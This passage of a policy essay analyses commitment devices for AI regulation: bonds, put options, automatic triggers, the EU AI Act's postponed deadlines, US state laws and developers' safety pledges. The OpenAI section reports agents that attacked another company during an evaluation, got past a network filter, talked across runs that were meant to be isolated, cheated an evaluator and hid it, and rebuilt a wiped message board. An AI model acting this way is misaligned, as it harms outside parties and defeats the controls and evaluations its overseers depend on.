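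Enforcement can also take years. In early 1999 Azurix paid almost $440 million for a water concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. According to Spiller and Tommasi, Azurix claimed that the province soon broke several written commitments, such as those on adjusting prices and investing in waterworks. Within two years Azurix decided to give up the concession and seek international arbitration. Investors can win such cases, as the tribunal awards against Spain over its solar tariffs show, but Spain had already cut the tariffs by then.

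Contracts protect developers better than they protect the public. If the regulator forgives a levy, neither party has a reason to enforce the contract, and nobody else can unless it gives victims that right. Developers could make contracts of their own, as the Windfall Clause proposes, but these would have the same problem if the beneficiaries had no right to sue.

#### Putting the government's money at stake

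Ismer and Neuhoff (2009) propose that governments commit to a minimum carbon price by issuing put options, which give the holder the right to sell permits to the government at a set price. Suppose the set price is €40. If a later government loosens its policy and the market price falls to €15, that government must pay €25 above the market price for each permit that holders sell, or €2.5 billion on 100 million permits. It can still change its policy if new evidence makes the change worth that much.

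A similar contract would work well against hold-up. The state could promise to refund any special tax above an agreed rate, so a later government would raise no extra money by exceeding that rate.

It would work much less well against forgiveness. Suppose the state promises to pay the victims a fixed sum whenever the regulator forgives part of a levy. Each unit paid costs society only the 0.3 lost in raising taxes, whereas forgiving the last 60 of the levy saves users 60. The regulator would therefore prefer to collect only if the promised payment exceeded 200.

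### A bond of 30

A more direct remedy for forgiveness is to have the developer's investors post money before release. Suppose they deposit a bond B with an independent custodian. If the model does harm, the custodian pays out first, and the developer pays the rest of the levy, up to the 40 it can afford. The regulator can then collect up to 40 + B without forcing the sale of a data centre and closing the service.

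A careless developer with a dangerous model then loses 40 + B, for any bond up to 60, while a careful one loses 20. Safety work costing 10 is worthwhile for the developer and its investors if

(1/5)(40 + B − 20) ≥ 10

so B must be at least 30. At exactly 30 they break even, and with slightly more they strictly prefer to do the work.

| Bond | Most the regulator can collect without closing the service | Expected saving from the safety work |
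|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 15 | 55 | 7 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 |
| 45 | 85 | 13 |
| 60 | 100 | 16 |

The bond solves the problems of a lenient regulator and a developer without enough money, because the cash is already set aside and nobody needs it to keep the service running. Reactor owners in America, by contrast, pay their nuclear premium only after an accident.

The investors who post the bond must be able to influence the developer, as shareholders can by insisting on the safety work. An outside insurer might post the bond instead, but the developer would have a reason to be careful only if the insurer inspected its work and charged careless developers more.

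A deposit also creates a new temptation for the state. Suppose there is a probability h that officials seize the whole bond and collect the 40 after any harm, even from a careful developer that owes only 20. The expected saving falls by a fraction h, and the bond has to satisfy

B ≥ 50/(1 − h) − 20

If h is 20%, the minimum rises from 30 to 42.5. If h is above 37.5%, even a bond covering all the harm would not make the developer careful, because it would expect to lose the money too often even if it were careful. Whoever holds the bond and whoever assesses the harm should therefore be independent of the officials who would spend the proceeds.

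Locking up money is also costly. If the bond earns 3 percentage points a year less than investors could get elsewhere, a bond of 30 costs them 0.9 a year. Society gains 6 from the safety work, which exceeds the total cost if the custodian returns the bond within six years, but not if it takes seven. A bond is therefore best for harms that appear soon after release.

### Triggers that nobody has to pull

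An automatic trigger changes policy when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. The rule was written while markets were calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

Stock prices are public, so an exchange doesn't have to ask traders for them. A trigger for frontier AI would more often depend on a test that the developer helps to run, or on a judgement by officials. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how the testers counted cheating that it could have fallen on either side of almost any threshold. Whoever decides how to count cheating could therefore decide whether the trigger is met.

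### Europe's postponed deadline

The European Union has tested both fixed dates and a proposed trigger. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, scheduled duties for many "high-risk" systems to begin on 2 August 2026. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs or assessing loan applications, and most are much less capable than a frontier model.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). Under that proposal, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available, and by a set date at the latest (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament rejected this trigger in favour of fixed dates.

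Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, the Commission's trigger would also have allowed 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. By choosing fixed dates, Parliament and the Council gave companies certainty but gave up the chance to start earlier if the standards arrived sooner.

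Changing the statute took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is slow compared with an agency's decision but quick for a law that companies had treated as settled. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records a provisional deal on 7 May, Parliament's endorsement on 16 June and the Council's adoption on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

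#### Why the European Union delayed

TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the delay would ensure that standards, specifications and guidelines were ready first, and that Europe was not backing down. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also refers to the delayed preparation of standards, and Legal 500 notes that its recitals also cite delays in setting up national authorities. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* thought the 2026 date had been practically impossible to meet.

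If so, the main cause was a lack of capacity. Legislators in 2024 would probably have agreed that companies should not have to comply until someone had written the standards, so the exception passes the test of whether they would have included it at the start. None of the stated reasons was new evidence that the systems were safer than expected.

Politics seems to have mattered too. TRT World cites media reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies and of concerns raised by Washington. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the law was discussed in terms of simplification and competitiveness. She had criticised the Act as too demanding, and she considers the changes more cosmetic than real, saying they only bought Brussels more time. Governments were also responsible for setting up the authorities that were late, and a government unenthusiastic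 about enforcement had little reason to hurry.

There is also a more worrying reason. Lawmakers acted amid concerns about whether companies were ready, as Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported. Suppose that preparing early costs a company 8, and that waiting costs 9 if the deadline holds, because it has to rush, but only 7 if the deadline moves. If d is the probability of a delay, the company should wait when

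9(1 − d) + 7d < 8

so it waits if it thinks a delay is more likely than not. If most companies reason this way, few will be ready, and the legislature will then want to delay. Farhi and Tirole's banks run short of cash together for a similar reason. A delay caused in this way is time-inconsistent, because the legislature would have liked companies to believe in the deadline and prepare.

For the listed uses, the postponement also gave companies 16 more months to release systems that may never have to comply with the Act. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities face separate terms.

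Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards. But the dates in the 2024 law didn't depend on them either, and they were still extended. Companies will have more reason to believe the new dates if they see the standards and national authorities in place on time.

#### The deadlines that held

The European Union kept to its timetable for the rules that matter most to frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission could fine them from 2 August 2026. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system began on the same day, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable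 form.

These kept promises count against the idea that any AI deadline will slip once companies complain, but they are fairly easy to keep. The duties on general-purpose models require paperwork rather than an expensive redesign, and the Commission's power to levy a fine is weak evidence that it would collect one large enough to endanger a service many Europeans use.

### American laws and the White House accord

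New York and Illinois have both passed frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, whose main duties start later. The RAISE Act's main duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As of December 2026, it is still unclear from either law whether a state will enforce its rules against a major developer.

A delay that a legislature writes into the original law does not break a promise. It gives developers time to prepare, and Kydland and Prescott recommended such delays. But it also gives opponents time to seek changes before anyone has seen the law work. State legislatures can amend their own laws, and Congress could override them, so developers have two levels of government to lobby.

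The federal government has chosen a weaker commitment device. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Any company can abandon it with only some embarrassment, and it commits the government to little.

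The choice of a voluntary accord seems to have been political. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that the president was resisting calls for restraint at the time. About two months is too short to tell whether the companies are keeping to the accord. An auditor's first critical report would be a better test of that than their signatures.

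### Pledges by developers

Developers also make public if-then pledges, in which a company promises to take specified precautions or stop if a model reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such risk management remains voluntary. A company can usually undo its pledge by publishing a new version.

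#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reason was competition. A simple example shows why an unconditional pledge is hard to keep. Suppose that two rivals can each continue or pause, with these gains and losses for one of them compared with both continuing:

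| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 15 | −20 |
| Developer continues | 25 | 0 |

Each developer would be better off if both paused, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. A developer that had promised to pause alone would lose 20 by keeping its promise. It might also think its pause made nobody safer if a less careful rival took its place.

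The change still looks partly time-inconsistent. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge, so the pledge could put it at a disadvantage without anything unforeseen happening. An exception for close competition would have removed most of the original pledge's force, because the pledge would have applied only when no rival was near, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic least. The revised promise is easier to believe but applies in fewer of the cases people worry about.

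Long-term spending commitments make a pause even harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements commit the company for years, so it would still owe much of the money if it stopped work.

#### OpenAI stops training and shelves a release

OpenAI did halt training or a release several times in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, after the discovery that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and use with tools, after an agent in a training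 run had got past a network filter. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

New evidence best explains these decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that investigators of the earlier incidents found that agents had communicated across runs meant to be separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. A company that had foreseen such findings would surely have planned to stop if they occurred.

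The episode is encouraging because shelving a finished model is costly, and OpenAI did it while its rivals carried on. But an agent that escapes its developer's controls could also get the developer sued, hacked or embarrassed, so OpenAI had a stronger private reason to act than if the harm had fallen only on strangers. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, since its stated condition was its own confidence in its additional safeguards. Its newest flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders have no published threshold for judging whether OpenAI waited long enough.

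#### Giving an outsider the power to stop

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. This would help each company see whether the other was keeping a promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They propose that companies first publish who has the authority to stop a system. A contract would later give an outsider that authority, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. They consider a power to stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

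A contract between developers could also use a bond. In the example of the two rivals, suppose each deposits slightly more than 20 and forfeits it if it continues after an independent evaluator calls for a pause. Each then does better by pausing, even if it expects the other to continue. Neither would post the money alone, because it could lose 20 by keeping its word, but both would gain 15 if they posted it together. The evaluator would have to detect secret training, and the contract would have to include every developer close enough to the frontier to take advantage of the pause.
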